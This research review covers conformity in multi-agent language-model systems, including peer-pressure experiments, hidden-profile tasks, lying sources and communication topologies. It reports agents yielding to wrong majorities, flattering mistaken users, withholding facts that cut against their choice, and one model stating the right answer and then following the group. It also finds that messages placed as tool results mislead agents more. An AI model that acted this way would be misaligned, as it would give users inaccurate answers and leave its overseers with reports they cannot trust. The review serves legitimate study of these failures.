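Kumarappan and Mujoo also identified 100 activation patterns that changed most under pressure and reset them to their usual values, which lowered the probability of the peers' wrong answer by 21.9 points. They conclude that pressure suppresses normal reasoning rather than switching on a special mechanism for sycophancy, because most of the effect came from restoring patterns that the peers' messages had weakened. But the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, and the rest of the 21.9 points went to the other wrong options.

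These findings don't contradict those of Shehata and Li, because the models and tasks are so different. A small model that must pick a letter immediately can't write out a correct derivation and then give a different answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo call this a limitation and propose extending the work to models that write out their reasoning.

### How the messages reach the model

The activations also showed that the same messages can have very different effects depending on how the system delivers them. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, with markers that distinguish the user's text from the model's own earlier replies and from the results of software tools. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the peers' messages in each of these kinds of turn. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model yielded to the wrong answer.

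| Peers | In the user's turn | As the model's own earlier replies | As a tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong | 75.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| Two wrong, one right | 5.3 | 24.5 | 44.3 |
| Three wrong, one right | 12.8 | 60.3 | 76.8 |

A developer who stores peers' messages as the agent's own replies may therefore make the agent much easier to mislead. One correct peer helped in every case. A correct peer that stated its answer without giving reasons still provided most of this benefit, lowering the rate in the user's turn from 75.8% to 13.3%.

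This effect is much stronger than the one Soffer and colleagues found when they added a correct ally to a wrong majority. One likely reason is that Kumarappan and Mujoo used only questions that the model could already answer with high confidence. They also replaced one of three wrong peers with a correct one, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding a dissenter from that of removing a wrong peer.

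When the prompt contained the three arguments without names or a summary, the model yielded 35.8% of the time. Adding a sentence saying that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81.0%. The model yielded 64.0% of the time when the prompt only stated that the wrong option was correct, with no arguments or peers. A model can therefore abandon a correct answer without a group to conform to, as in Hu and Qu's experiment with unattributed text.

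An instruction to be sceptical of claims about other models cut the rate from 75.8% to 10.8% when the prompt named the peers. When the prompt used the plain statement, which mentions no other model, the instruction cut the rate only from 64.0% to 50.3%. It seems to work mainly against messages that mention other models.

All these rates need some caution because Kumarappan and Mujoo calculated them from the model's activations, not its written answers. They counted the model as yielding if its activations at layer 25 were closer to the average for the wrong letter than to the average for the right one. This measure worked less well when the prompt didn't force an immediate choice. After they recalibrated it for such prompts with 400 questions, the rate was 68.0% with four wrong peers and 8.3% with four right ones. With 2,000 calibration questions, the rates were 49.3% and 38.5%. They argue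 that the smaller set matches the test questions better, but the rates vary so much with the calibration set that it is unwise to use them to estimate how often a deployed agent would change its answer.

### Is training on people's ratings the cause?

If sycophancy comes from training models on people's ratings, a model without this training should resist its peers better. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this by comparing four instruction-tuned models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. For each pair, they used only questions that both versions answered correctly with high probability without peers.

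The base model yielded at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the peers' messages appeared as the model's own earlier replies, Qwen's base model yielded 92.0% of the time and its tuned version 37.9%. When the messages appeared in the user's turn, both versions yielded 4.8% of the time. A model can therefore adopt a wrong answer from its context without having been trained on ratings, and further training can make it do so less often.

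Such training could still be harmful. Both exceptions came from Mistral. With the messages in the user's turn, its base model yielded 58.2% of the time, while the tuned version yielded 87.2% of the time on a larger set of questions. Instruction tuning also combines several kinds of training, including imitation of example answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of people's ratings. A larger benefit from the examples could hide a harmful effect of the ratings.

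The base models' behaviour may also have a simpler explanation than deference. A base model is trained to continue text plausibly. If the text contains three arguments for option A and a statement that everyone agrees on A, then A is a likely continuation of "The correct answer is (", even if the model would otherwise have chosen D. A tuned model may retain some of this tendency. In that case, training against approval-seeking would fix only part of the problem, because the wrong answer would still be in the text the model reads.

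## What makes an agent give way

How often an agent adopts a peer's wrong answer depends on the question, the model and the way the prompt presents the peers. A developer can test all three before deployment, and some are easy to change.

### Hard questions and plausible answers

Models conform more on tasks they find difficult. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 models nine tasks, ranging from matching lines drawn in text characters to science exams and logic puzzles. For each model, they ranked the tasks by how hard the other eleven models found them. Models tended to conform more on the harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Zhu and colleagues had also found more conformity where a model was less accurate or less confident.

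Larger models might conform less because they find fewer questions hard. Soffer and colleagues favour this explanation, but their evidence is incomplete. Model size was closely correlated with accuracy (rank correlation 0.95), but neither significantly predicted a model's average conformity when it answered without reasoning. Twelve models are too few to settle the question. However, the four largest models, with at least 27 billion parameters each, exceeded 20% conformity in only two of 36 combinations of model and task.

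Uncertainty also affects which answers a model will accept. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word, such as one describing the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model filled in each blank 100 times, which showed the words it already considered suitable. It then chose between two candidate words, first on its own and then after reading that up to ten participants had all chosen the word it had picked less often.

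A single participant choosing a word that the model had sometimes written itself raised that word's share of the model's choices by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. Ten participants also shifted models from their most frequent word towards words the models had never written. The increase was 30 points when the new word kept nearly the same meaning in the sentence, 24 points when it changed the meaning somewhat, and zero when it changed the meaning a lot.

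Several words can fit these blanks, so the shifts aren't errors. But factual questions may show the same pattern, which would be a problem for teams whose agents all run on the same model. Copies of a model tend to consider the same alternatives, so a peer's mistake will often be an answer the agent was already close to giving.

Conformity grew as the number of participants rose from one to five, but changed by less than three points between five and ten. Weng and colleagues also examined the effect of majority size in BenchForm.

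### Wrong answers that come with reasons

In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and changed only what a single peer wrote in support of that answer. Agents adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no reasons, 78.2% when it gave reasoning that was invalid or didn't bear on the choice, and 87.0% when its reasoning was wrong but specific to the question.

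More than half of the increase therefore came from text that offered no real support. Agents seem to respond partly to the presence of an explanation, so a system that passes on its agents' reasoning can make their mistakes more persuasive, even if it also helps correct answers spread.

### Peers from the same group or another one

In their main experiment, Soffer and colleagues tested whether a peer's identity matters when its answer stays the same. Each of the 12 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) first answered a question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a new conversation, preceded by the answers of seven scripted peers who all chose the same wrong option. Both the peers and the model answered with only a letter. When the peers had no identity labels, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

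The experimenters then told the model which group it and each peer belonged to. In one version the groups were called Blue and Green and had no other meaning. In another they were AI assistants and humans, and in a third, the model's own family and GPT models. The table averages the three versions. Figures in brackets come from a repeat of the experiment in which the models explained their reasoning before answering.

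| Wrong majority | Unanimous | One correct ally from the agent's group | One correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's group | 16.7% (8.1%) | 16.4% (7.1%) | 21.4% (8.0%) |
| From the other group | 7.6% (5.6%) | 5.2% (3.9%) | 8.3% (5.3%) |

The models conformed 9.1 percentage points more to a unanimous majority from their own group than to one from the other group. This gap is well established. It is less certain that a majority from their own group raised conformity above the unlabelled rate, from 13.3% to 16.7% (95% interval for the increase, 0.6 to 6.3 points). Conformity fell most when the groups were meaningless colours, to 4.2% for a majority from the other colour. It was 11.8% for a human majority, not reliably lower than for an unlabelled one. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models may already have assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

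People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, on which Soffer and colleagues based theirs, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from the subject's own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

Lower conformity to outsiders isn't necessarily better judgement. An agent that discounts outsiders may also discount their corrections. The experiment couldn't measure this, because it scored only questions that the model had answered correctly alone, and the majority was always wrong.

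Labels that suggest trustworthiness had a larger effect than group membership. When the prompt didn't mention the agent's own status, conformity was 19.6% with a wrong majority labelled as safety-aligned or safety-audited, and 6.2% with one labelled as lacking this credential. A safety audit doesn't show who is right on a chemistry question, so developers should treat such labels as input that can mislead an agent, along with the job titles that Qu and colleagues tested and the order of auditors' names. Hiding the labels is one possible remedy, which a later section discusses.

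### An ally who dissents

In Asch's experiments, one truthful partner reduced people's errors by about three quarters. Replacing one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one did not have this effect on the models. Without labels, conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%.

With labels, an ally from the same group as the majority also made little difference. An ally from the opposite group strengthened the effect the majority's label already had. Conformity rose to 21.4% when only the majority belonged to the agent's group, and fell to 5.2% when only the ally did.

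This may be because the members of a unanimous majority all carry one label, while a dissenter who visibly carries the other turns the disagreement into one between insiders and an outsider. Asch's partner had no such label, so the unlabelled ally is the closest comparison with his experiments on people.

This could matter when a human reviews the work of AI agents. Without written reasoning, agents conformed to a unanimous AI majority 17.4% of the time, and the rate rose to 20.0% when a human replaced one member of the majority and gave the correct answer. With written reasoning, the same replacement lowered the rate from 8.1% to 6.9%. Both changes are small, but the increase is a reason not to treat a human reviewer's answer as just another vote in an agent's prompt.

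Unlabelled allies also affected large and small models differently, which the average does not show. The next table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer as more of the seven peers gave the correct one.

| Correct peers | 3–4 billion parameters | 7–14 billion | 27–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
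| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The largest models became less likely to conform as soon as one peer gave the correct answer. The smaller ones hardly improved until three peers were correct, when the wrong answer led by only four votes to three. Much of the smaller models' drop in conformity came before the wrong answer was outnumbered, although Soffer and colleagues describe these models as abandoning a wrong answer once it is outnumbered. The group of smallest models includes only two, and one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed far more than any other model in the study.

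### Stronger debaters

A more capable peer may give better reasons, or may just be more persuasive. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal pay. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three rounds, a neutral agent running on GPT-4o chose the debater it found most persuasive.

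The experimenters varied the number of debaters on each side and used larger or smaller models from the same company, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. The table averages each line-up's results from arguing for and against the proposal. The last column shows how often the side would win if the neutral agent picked a debater at random.

| Side | Opponents | Rounds won | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
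| One stronger model | One weaker model | 67.3% | 50.0% |
| One stronger model | Two weaker models | 62.1% | 33.3% |
| Two stronger models | One weaker model | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Two copies of a model | One copy of the same model | 63.5% | 66.7% |

One stronger debater beat two weaker ones in most rounds, even though the neutral agent had twice as many debaters to choose from on the weaker side, so the effect of capability is larger than it first appears. The number of debaters on a side may have no effect. Choi, Kim and colleagues report that the neutral agent conformed to the majority, but two debaters beat one equally capable opponent slightly less often than they would have if the agent had picked a debater at random.

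The capability effect also varied with the models. In one-against-one debates, having the stronger model raised a side's share of wins by 13 to 25 points in three of the four pairs tested, and by 67 points in the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B against Qwen2.5-3B. Choi, Kim and colleagues attribute the larger increase to the smallest models' poor debating, so the pooled results may exaggerate the advantage of a moderately stronger model.

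The topics have no answer key, and the neutral agent was instructed to choose the most persuasive debater, so none of these choices is an error. The neutral agent also had prior leanings. In a test before the debates, it favoured equal-pay legislation 80% of the time, opposed it 1% of the time, and otherwise chose neither side. The experiment balanced these leanings by giving each side the same advantages in turn. It shows what persuades GPT-4o, but not whether a stronger model leads other agents to more accurate answers. On factual questions, a stronger peer is usually right more often, but its mistakes may also be harder to resist.

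### A mistaken user

A user's stated opinion can influence every agent before any of them reads a peer's message. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters discuss multiple-choice questions for which the user had endorsed a wrong answer. Each agent first judged alone whether the user was correct. In each later round, it saw the other agents' latest one-word verdicts and judged again. Each condition used 250 questions from five subjects, with three runs per question for three ways of measuring sycophancy.

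Accuracy fell as the discussion continued, so agents that accepted the user's claim seem to have led others to accept it too. The evidence is inconclusive because the experiment had no control condition without peers and the agents couldn't see their own previous verdicts.

As a remedy, Kasprova and colleagues rated how sycophantic each model was and showed agents their peers' ratings during the discussion. The ratings had four levels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how readily each model endorsed a user's wrong answer on a separate set of 250 questions. Showing them raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 points, and the same ratings raised it by 14 points on 15 new subjects. Scores from models judging alone worked better than scores from trial discussions, which would have taken more resources to collect.

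The gain may not carry over to ordinary use, because the user in these tests was always wrong. An agent could answer every question correctly by rejecting whatever the user said. The explanation of the levels may have encouraged agents to do this, because it mentioned users' "incorrect" stances. Randomly assigned levels also tended to reduce sycophancy, though by less than the real ones, so part of the benefit probably came from the warning itself. A fair test would include users who are right and count how often agents reject their answers.

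Kasprova and colleagues also say their rankings don't require correct answers. The formulas don't use them, but the researchers needed them to make sure the user endorsed a wrong answer. A developer can run the same check with an existing test set, but not with unlabelled questions from real users.

Their analysis of who influenced whom is less informative. It counts a peer as an influence whenever an agent switches to the verdict that the peer gave in the round before. Since there are only two possible verdicts, every switch is credited to all the peers on the other side, including any that had no effect. By this count, Llama-3B accounted for 23% to 27% of the switches made by each of the other agents, when an equal split among five peers would be 20%. The rankings lowered its share for two agents, left it about the same for two others and raised it slightly for Qwen-32B, the largest model.

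### Reasoning before answering

In an experiment by Soffer and colleagues, asking models to explain their reasoning before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. They conclude that it also removed most of the effect of group labels, because conformity to each labelled majority then did not differ significantly from conformity to an unlabelled one. But a direct comparison shows that some effect remained, with models conforming 2.4 points more to their own group than to the other (95% interval 1.2 to 3.7).

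Qu and colleagues found that reasoning had a similar benefit but also a drawback. When all six peers were wrong, models abandoned 36.5% of their right answers with reasoning, compared with 63.9% without it. But reasoning also made models less likely to correct a wrong answer, even when every peer gave the right one. This is possibly because the reasoning behind the first answer stayed in the conversation, so the model could keep following it even if it supported a mistake.

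Soffer and colleagues would miss this drawback because their design excludes questions that the model first got wrong. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) cites an older argument that those who depend on communication can't protect themselves by becoming harder to persuade in general, because they would also reject what is worth learning. Reasoning should help most when the agent can work out the answer itself, as in a calculation, and least when it needs a fact it doesn't know.

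Tests in which a model may reply only with a letter make it easy to vary one condition at a time, but these results show that they overstate how often an agent that reasons first will adopt a wrong answer. The 12 open-weight models are also much weaker than the best current ones. The answer-only rates are most relevant to systems that run small models without reasoning to save money.

### Which effects hold across models

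Even on Asch's own task, conformity varies with the model and the prompt. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three open models a line-matching task after five scripted peers had given a wrong answer. When the prompt presented it as a routine group task, none of the models conformed in any of 120 trials. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, the two Llama models stayed at or near zero, but gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time. Some of its responses stated the correct answer and then followed the group, so it may have been acting out the result it associated with the experiment.

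Soffer and colleagues also tested one of the Llama models, Llama-3.1-8B, which conformed on more than 32% of the line-matching trials it had solved alone. Their lines were rows of text characters, which the smaller models often failed to match even without peers. Bose appears to have given the lengths as numbers, which would make the task much easier. The difference in conformity fits the finding that models conform more when they struggle. The prompt used by Soffer and colleagues might also have had some effect, since it told the models that they were in a study of visual perception.

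Models also vary widely within a single experiment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that the share of agents giving in to a majority ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model, although the Llama prompts had a different format. Qwen3.6-27B gave in 39% of the time, more than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Among the models that Kasprova and colleagues tested alone, Qwen-14B agreed most with mistaken users and Qwen-32B almost never did. Larger models are therefore not always more independent. The newest models also differed in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, where, with ten participants, the shift towards another word the model had itself used ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

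Difficulty or uncertainty has the most consistent effect, which appears in several experiments with different models and tasks. Reasoning before answering made agents less likely to adopt wrong answers from others in both studies covered here that tested it, but only one checked whether it also made them less likely to accept correct ones. Group labels affected most of the 12 models in the expected direction, but the evidence comes from one set of prompts.

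A lone ally has the least predictable effect. Soffer and colleagues cite one study in which a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks and another in which a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. In their own experiment without labels, one ally increased conformity in five of the 12 models, by up to 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Developers who plan to add a dissenting agent should test it with the model, labels and reasoning settings that the system will use.

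## When one agent holds the decisive evidence

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the same information, so the agents had little to tell each other. Adding agents has a clearer purpose when each knows something the others don't. Psychologists have studied this situation since 1985 with the hidden profile, a group task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts known to only one member favour the right one.

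Suppose four agents have to hire one of two candidates, Cole or Reed, and every fact counts equally. All four have the same three facts in favour of Cole and the same one in favour of Reed. Each agent also has one fact in favour of Reed that no other agent has. On its own, each agent has three facts for Cole and two for Reed, so it would choose Cole. Together, they have five facts for Reed and three for Cole.

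If the four agents answer independently and then vote, all four choose Cole. Exchanging answers doesn't help, because each agent learns only that the other three agree with it, and their agreement is based on the same shared facts.

The agents have to exchange more than one private fact. If A states its fact, B, C and D each count three points for Cole and three for Reed, but A still prefers Cole. If B then states its own, C and D prefer Reed, while A and B are undecided. All four prefer Reed only after a third agent states its fact.

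This can go wrong in three ways, and all of them can end in the same vote for Cole.

| Failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| No one states the fact | Search the agents' messages for it |
| The others ignore a stated fact | Check whether the group still chooses wrongly when its messages contain enough facts to settle the question |
| The holder drops the fact once the others agree | Compare the holder's messages and off-record answers before and after the others agree |

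### Anthropic's hidden-profile test

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a test of this kind on the company's models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments or two properties, and then voted. The better option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Each model played 400 episodes, so chance can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest.

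Most of the groups picked the better option less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The single agent's score shows that the models could weigh the facts. But the published results cover only the final votes. Anthropic compares the agents with human groups, whose private facts are "never volunteered or not pressed once a consensus has formed", but doesn't count how often either happened among the agents. The results therefore show that groups fail, but not which of the three failures is responsible.

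### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that West City and East Town are ready to receive people. One agent also knows that the river has risen to just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

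Eight tasks were written by hand or came from studies of people, and GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. Li, Naito and Shirado chose those 57 from 200 candidates, keeping only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own.

Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, while GPT-5-Nano's accuracy did not improve.

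The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks, in 24 groups of four who chatted for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All the facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between partial and full information for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. People were better than GPT-4.1 at pooling facts on these tasks, but still far from good at it. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis in which human groups discussed shared information much more than private information.

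To find out where the agents failed, Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main failure was that no one stated them. The starting figures look unusually low, since Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark, but 98.2% is far above that score too.

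The agents may have left some facts unshared because the prompt told them to keep each message to one or two sentences. Still, asking them to share everything raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 23.3% to 46.7% on the three tasks also given to people. A fixed procedure worked better, with GPT-4.1 reaching 80.0% on the 18 tasks. In each of two rounds, every agent had to state one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option. Each agent then had to summarize the evidence before voting. HiddenBench doesn't collect agents' private answers, so it can't show whether any agent favoured the right option but went along with the group.

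### Facts that never come up

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, searched agents' messages for private facts in two-round HiddenBench discussions with three models. Agents stated at most 2.4% of these facts in full. The search would have missed paraphrases, but other results also suggest that agents rarely shared what only they knew. A new agent that read the whole discussion chose correctly 22% to 34% of the time, compared with 34% to 37% for one that read nothing and 62% to 90% for one given a list of all the facts. Reading the discussions lowered accuracy because they repeated the misleading shared facts and left out the rest.

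A system's message format can also prevent agents from stating a fact. In an example from Chu and Shen (2026), *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each puts the chance of a match at 50%, so neither learns anything when they exchange estimates. In a test built on comparisons like this, combining the agents' exact probabilities gave 44 correct predictions out of 60, while passing on the facts gave 60. Debates in which agents exchange only answers and confidence scores can lose the decisive fact in the same way.

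More capable models don't always share more information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximize their group's revenue in a task where helping others cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication and showed that several capable models were withholding information they could have shared.

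The newest models are much better at drawing out facts. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) paired each model with a scripted teammate who holds the decisive fact but doesn't see that it matters. The model has to keep asking until the fact comes out. Each model was scored only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94% of these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 92% and GPT-6 Astra 91%, but Claude Fable 5.1 passed only 74% and seven open-weight models averaged 30%. HiddenBench's results for 2025 models therefore probably understate what the best current models can do. However, this test measures asking, and a model that asks well may still fail to volunteer a fact that no one asks for.

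### Facts that carry too little weight

Imel and colleagues isolated the second failure by giving an agent a written list of every fact, each labeled with the agents who had stated it. They built 60 decision problems and varied which facts were shared or private, without changing the wording. In the usual hidden profile, where the useful facts are private, Qwen2.5-7B was right 54.4% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 72.8%. Removing the labels raised these figures by 14.4, 13.3 and 24.4 percentage points.

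The labels made the misleading facts look better supported, because four agents had stated each of them. But all four had received those facts from the experimenters, so the repetition added no evidence. When the useful facts were the shared ones, however, the labels helped, and removing them lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points.

HiddenBench showed little of this problem once agents disclosed everything, possibly because its private facts tend to rule options out. In these 60 decisions, the agent had to weigh several modest facts on each side, and the right option led by only two points. A group is probably less likely to ignore a stated fact when that fact is decisive by itself.

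### When the holder gives in

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded enough data to examine all three failures. Five agents chose between two job candidates over three rounds. In each round, each agent published a recommendation and could reveal one private finding, and the researchers used a separate model call to ask for its off-record answer. Some agents had enough private findings to identify the better candidate on their own, which made them dissenters from the start.

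The researchers model the fate of a correct minority with three rates. Let *c* be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the chance that it then adopts that answer off the record too. Let γ be the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by

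1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The minority grows if this exceeds 1, which requires *c* to be below

*c*\* = γ/(γ + *a*).

If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the limit is about 55%. If *a* is 0, the limit is 100%, because agents that only pretend to agree can still speak up later.

Discussion helped less in settings where *c* was further above its limit. But the measured *c* includes agents that changed their minds for good reasons, such as seeing new evidence. The model also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because it tracks agents' answers but not the facts they reveal.

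Mansuri and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening directly on the agents' public answers. When they replaced every public answer with the visible majority's answer, the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. When they published the agents' off-record answers instead, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models tested already gave the same answers in public and off the record, so hidden dissent wasn't limiting their performance.

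The agents' choice of which facts to reveal explains more. Models that reason before answering tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold contrary ones, so their groups often lacked the facts needed to answer. When these groups had the facts, they usually used them well. GPT-4o-mini's groups pooled enough facts more often but used them less reliably. The remedy for the same wrong vote can therefore depend on the model.

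### When one source lies

All of these tests reward an agent for believing a peer who has a fact that no one else knows. Anthropic paired its hidden-profile test with one that rewards an agent for doubting a peer. A single agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and the prompt includes no warning that a source may be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

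The scouts always deliver their reports and there is no group to give in to, so this test isolates how an agent weighs what it has read. The agent may give a false report too much weight. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found a similar weakness in groups of ten agents answering factual questions. When one agent kept asserting a false answer, 44.8% of the others ended up with that answer, compared with 0.6% without such an agent. Those that kept the right answer often failed to defend it, which resembles the third failure.

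It might seem that a general instruction to trust peers more, or less, would help. Anthropic argues that turning such a "simple dial" fixes one problem by making the other worse. Suppose an agent accepts a lone report with probability *t*, whether the report is true or false. If a share *h* of lone reports is true, the agent responds correctly with probability

*ht* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *t*).

Suppose an agent accepts another agent's reports with probability *t*, whether they are true or false. Raising *t* from 30% to 80% raises its success with true reports from 30% to 80% and lowers its success with false ones from 70% to 20%. If half the reports are true, the agent is right half the time whatever the value of *t*. It can do better only by accepting true reports more often than false ones.

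Anthropic doesn't report testing such an instruction, but HiddenBench offers related evidence. On three tasks, telling one of four agents to be adversarial raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1, whose agents had been settling on an answer too early. The same instruction lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, disrupting agents that were already pooling their facts.

The lying scout eventually contradicts other scouts who can see the same thing, whereas a private fact in a hidden profile usually adds something the others couldn't see and doesn't contradict them. An agent that checks for contradictions could therefore reject the lie and still accept the private fact. This check fails when only the liar can see the matter in question. The agent then needs the source's track record or a way to verify the claim.

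A group can answer correctly without finding the unreliable source. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in each team misleading evidence about a medical case or a disaster. The teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time, apparently because many questions didn't depend on the false information. If the team keeps its notes for later tasks, the false information stays in them and can affect the answer to a later question that depends on it.

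## Choosing which agents see each other's work

Developers choose which agents receive each other's messages, an arrangement called the topology. This choice affects whether a fact known to only one agent reaches the others that need it, and which agents a mistake can mislead. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) represents a topology as a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow links two agents if one receives the other's messages. Most systems that researchers have compared use one of five topologies or a mixture of them.

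| Topology | Who reads whom | Answers read per round by five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | No agent reads another's answer | 0 |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it, or all the earlier ones | 4, or 10 |
| Central coordinator | One agent assigns the work and reads the other four | 4 |
| Full exchange | Every agent reads every other | 20 |
| Sparse exchange | Each agent reads a few others, such as its two neighbours in a ring | 10 |

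### Following one error

Suppose five agents, A to E, must report a company's debt. The right figure is $3 million, but A misreads a filing and gets $30 million.

If all five agents work independently on the same question, the other four answer $3 million and a vote removes A's error. But if each agent researches a different part of the accounts, no other agent looks at the debt, and A's figure goes into the final report unchecked.

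In a chain, A writes the figure into a draft. B uses it to calculate that the company can't cover its interest payments, C concludes that the company may default, and D and E edit the text. If each of the four later agents has a 20% chance of noticing the error, the error remains in the final draft 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). The chance probably falls along the chain, because by the time E reads the draft, it also contains a calculation and a conclusion that agree with the wrong number.

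Now suppose E coordinates the other four. If E asks all of them for the debt, it sees one answer of $30 million and three of $3 million, and it can investigate. If it asks only A, it has to judge the figure without a second opinion. A misreading by E would be worse, since E could put it into every other agent's instructions.

In a full exchange, all four peers see A's answer after one round, along with any argument A gives for it. A also reads four answers that contradict its own, so A is most likely to correct itself in this arrangement.

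In a ring, only B and E read A's answer in the second round. C and D can't see the error until the third round, and then only if B or E has adopted it. The ring also slows corrections, and can prevent them. Suppose A and B both misread the filing, and every agent adopts the most common answer among those it has seen, including its own. In a full exchange, A and B are outnumbered three to two and switch. In the ring, A sees B's wrong answer and E's right one, so counting its own answer, the wrong figure wins two to one. The same happens to B, so neither ever switches. If C had also made the mistake, all five agents would have ended up wrong in the full exchange, while D and E would have kept the right answer in the ring.

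### How a sequence of agents can ignore its own evidence

Chains have another weakness, even if every agent reasons perfectly. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each has its own piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can read the earlier agents' answers but not their evidence. When the cases for yes and no are equally strong, an agent follows its own evidence.

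1. The first agent's evidence points to yes, so it answers yes.
2. The second agent's evidence also points to yes, so it answers yes. Had its evidence pointed to no, the odds would have been even and it would have answered no. Both answers so far therefore reveal the evidence behind them.
3. The third agent's evidence points to no. It knows of two pieces of evidence for yes and one for no, which makes yes 70% likely, as in the lease calculation at the start. It answers yes.
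4. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have answered yes whatever its evidence was, so it learns nothing from that answer. This puts it in the same position as the third agent. It answers yes too, and so does every agent after it.

Economists call this an information cascade. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025) defines it as occurring when an agent's decision no longer depends on its private signal. Even if agents three to ten all had evidence for "no", all ten agents would still answer "yes". Pooling the group's evidence, eight pieces for "no" and two for "yes", would give odds of 161 to 1 that "no" is correct.

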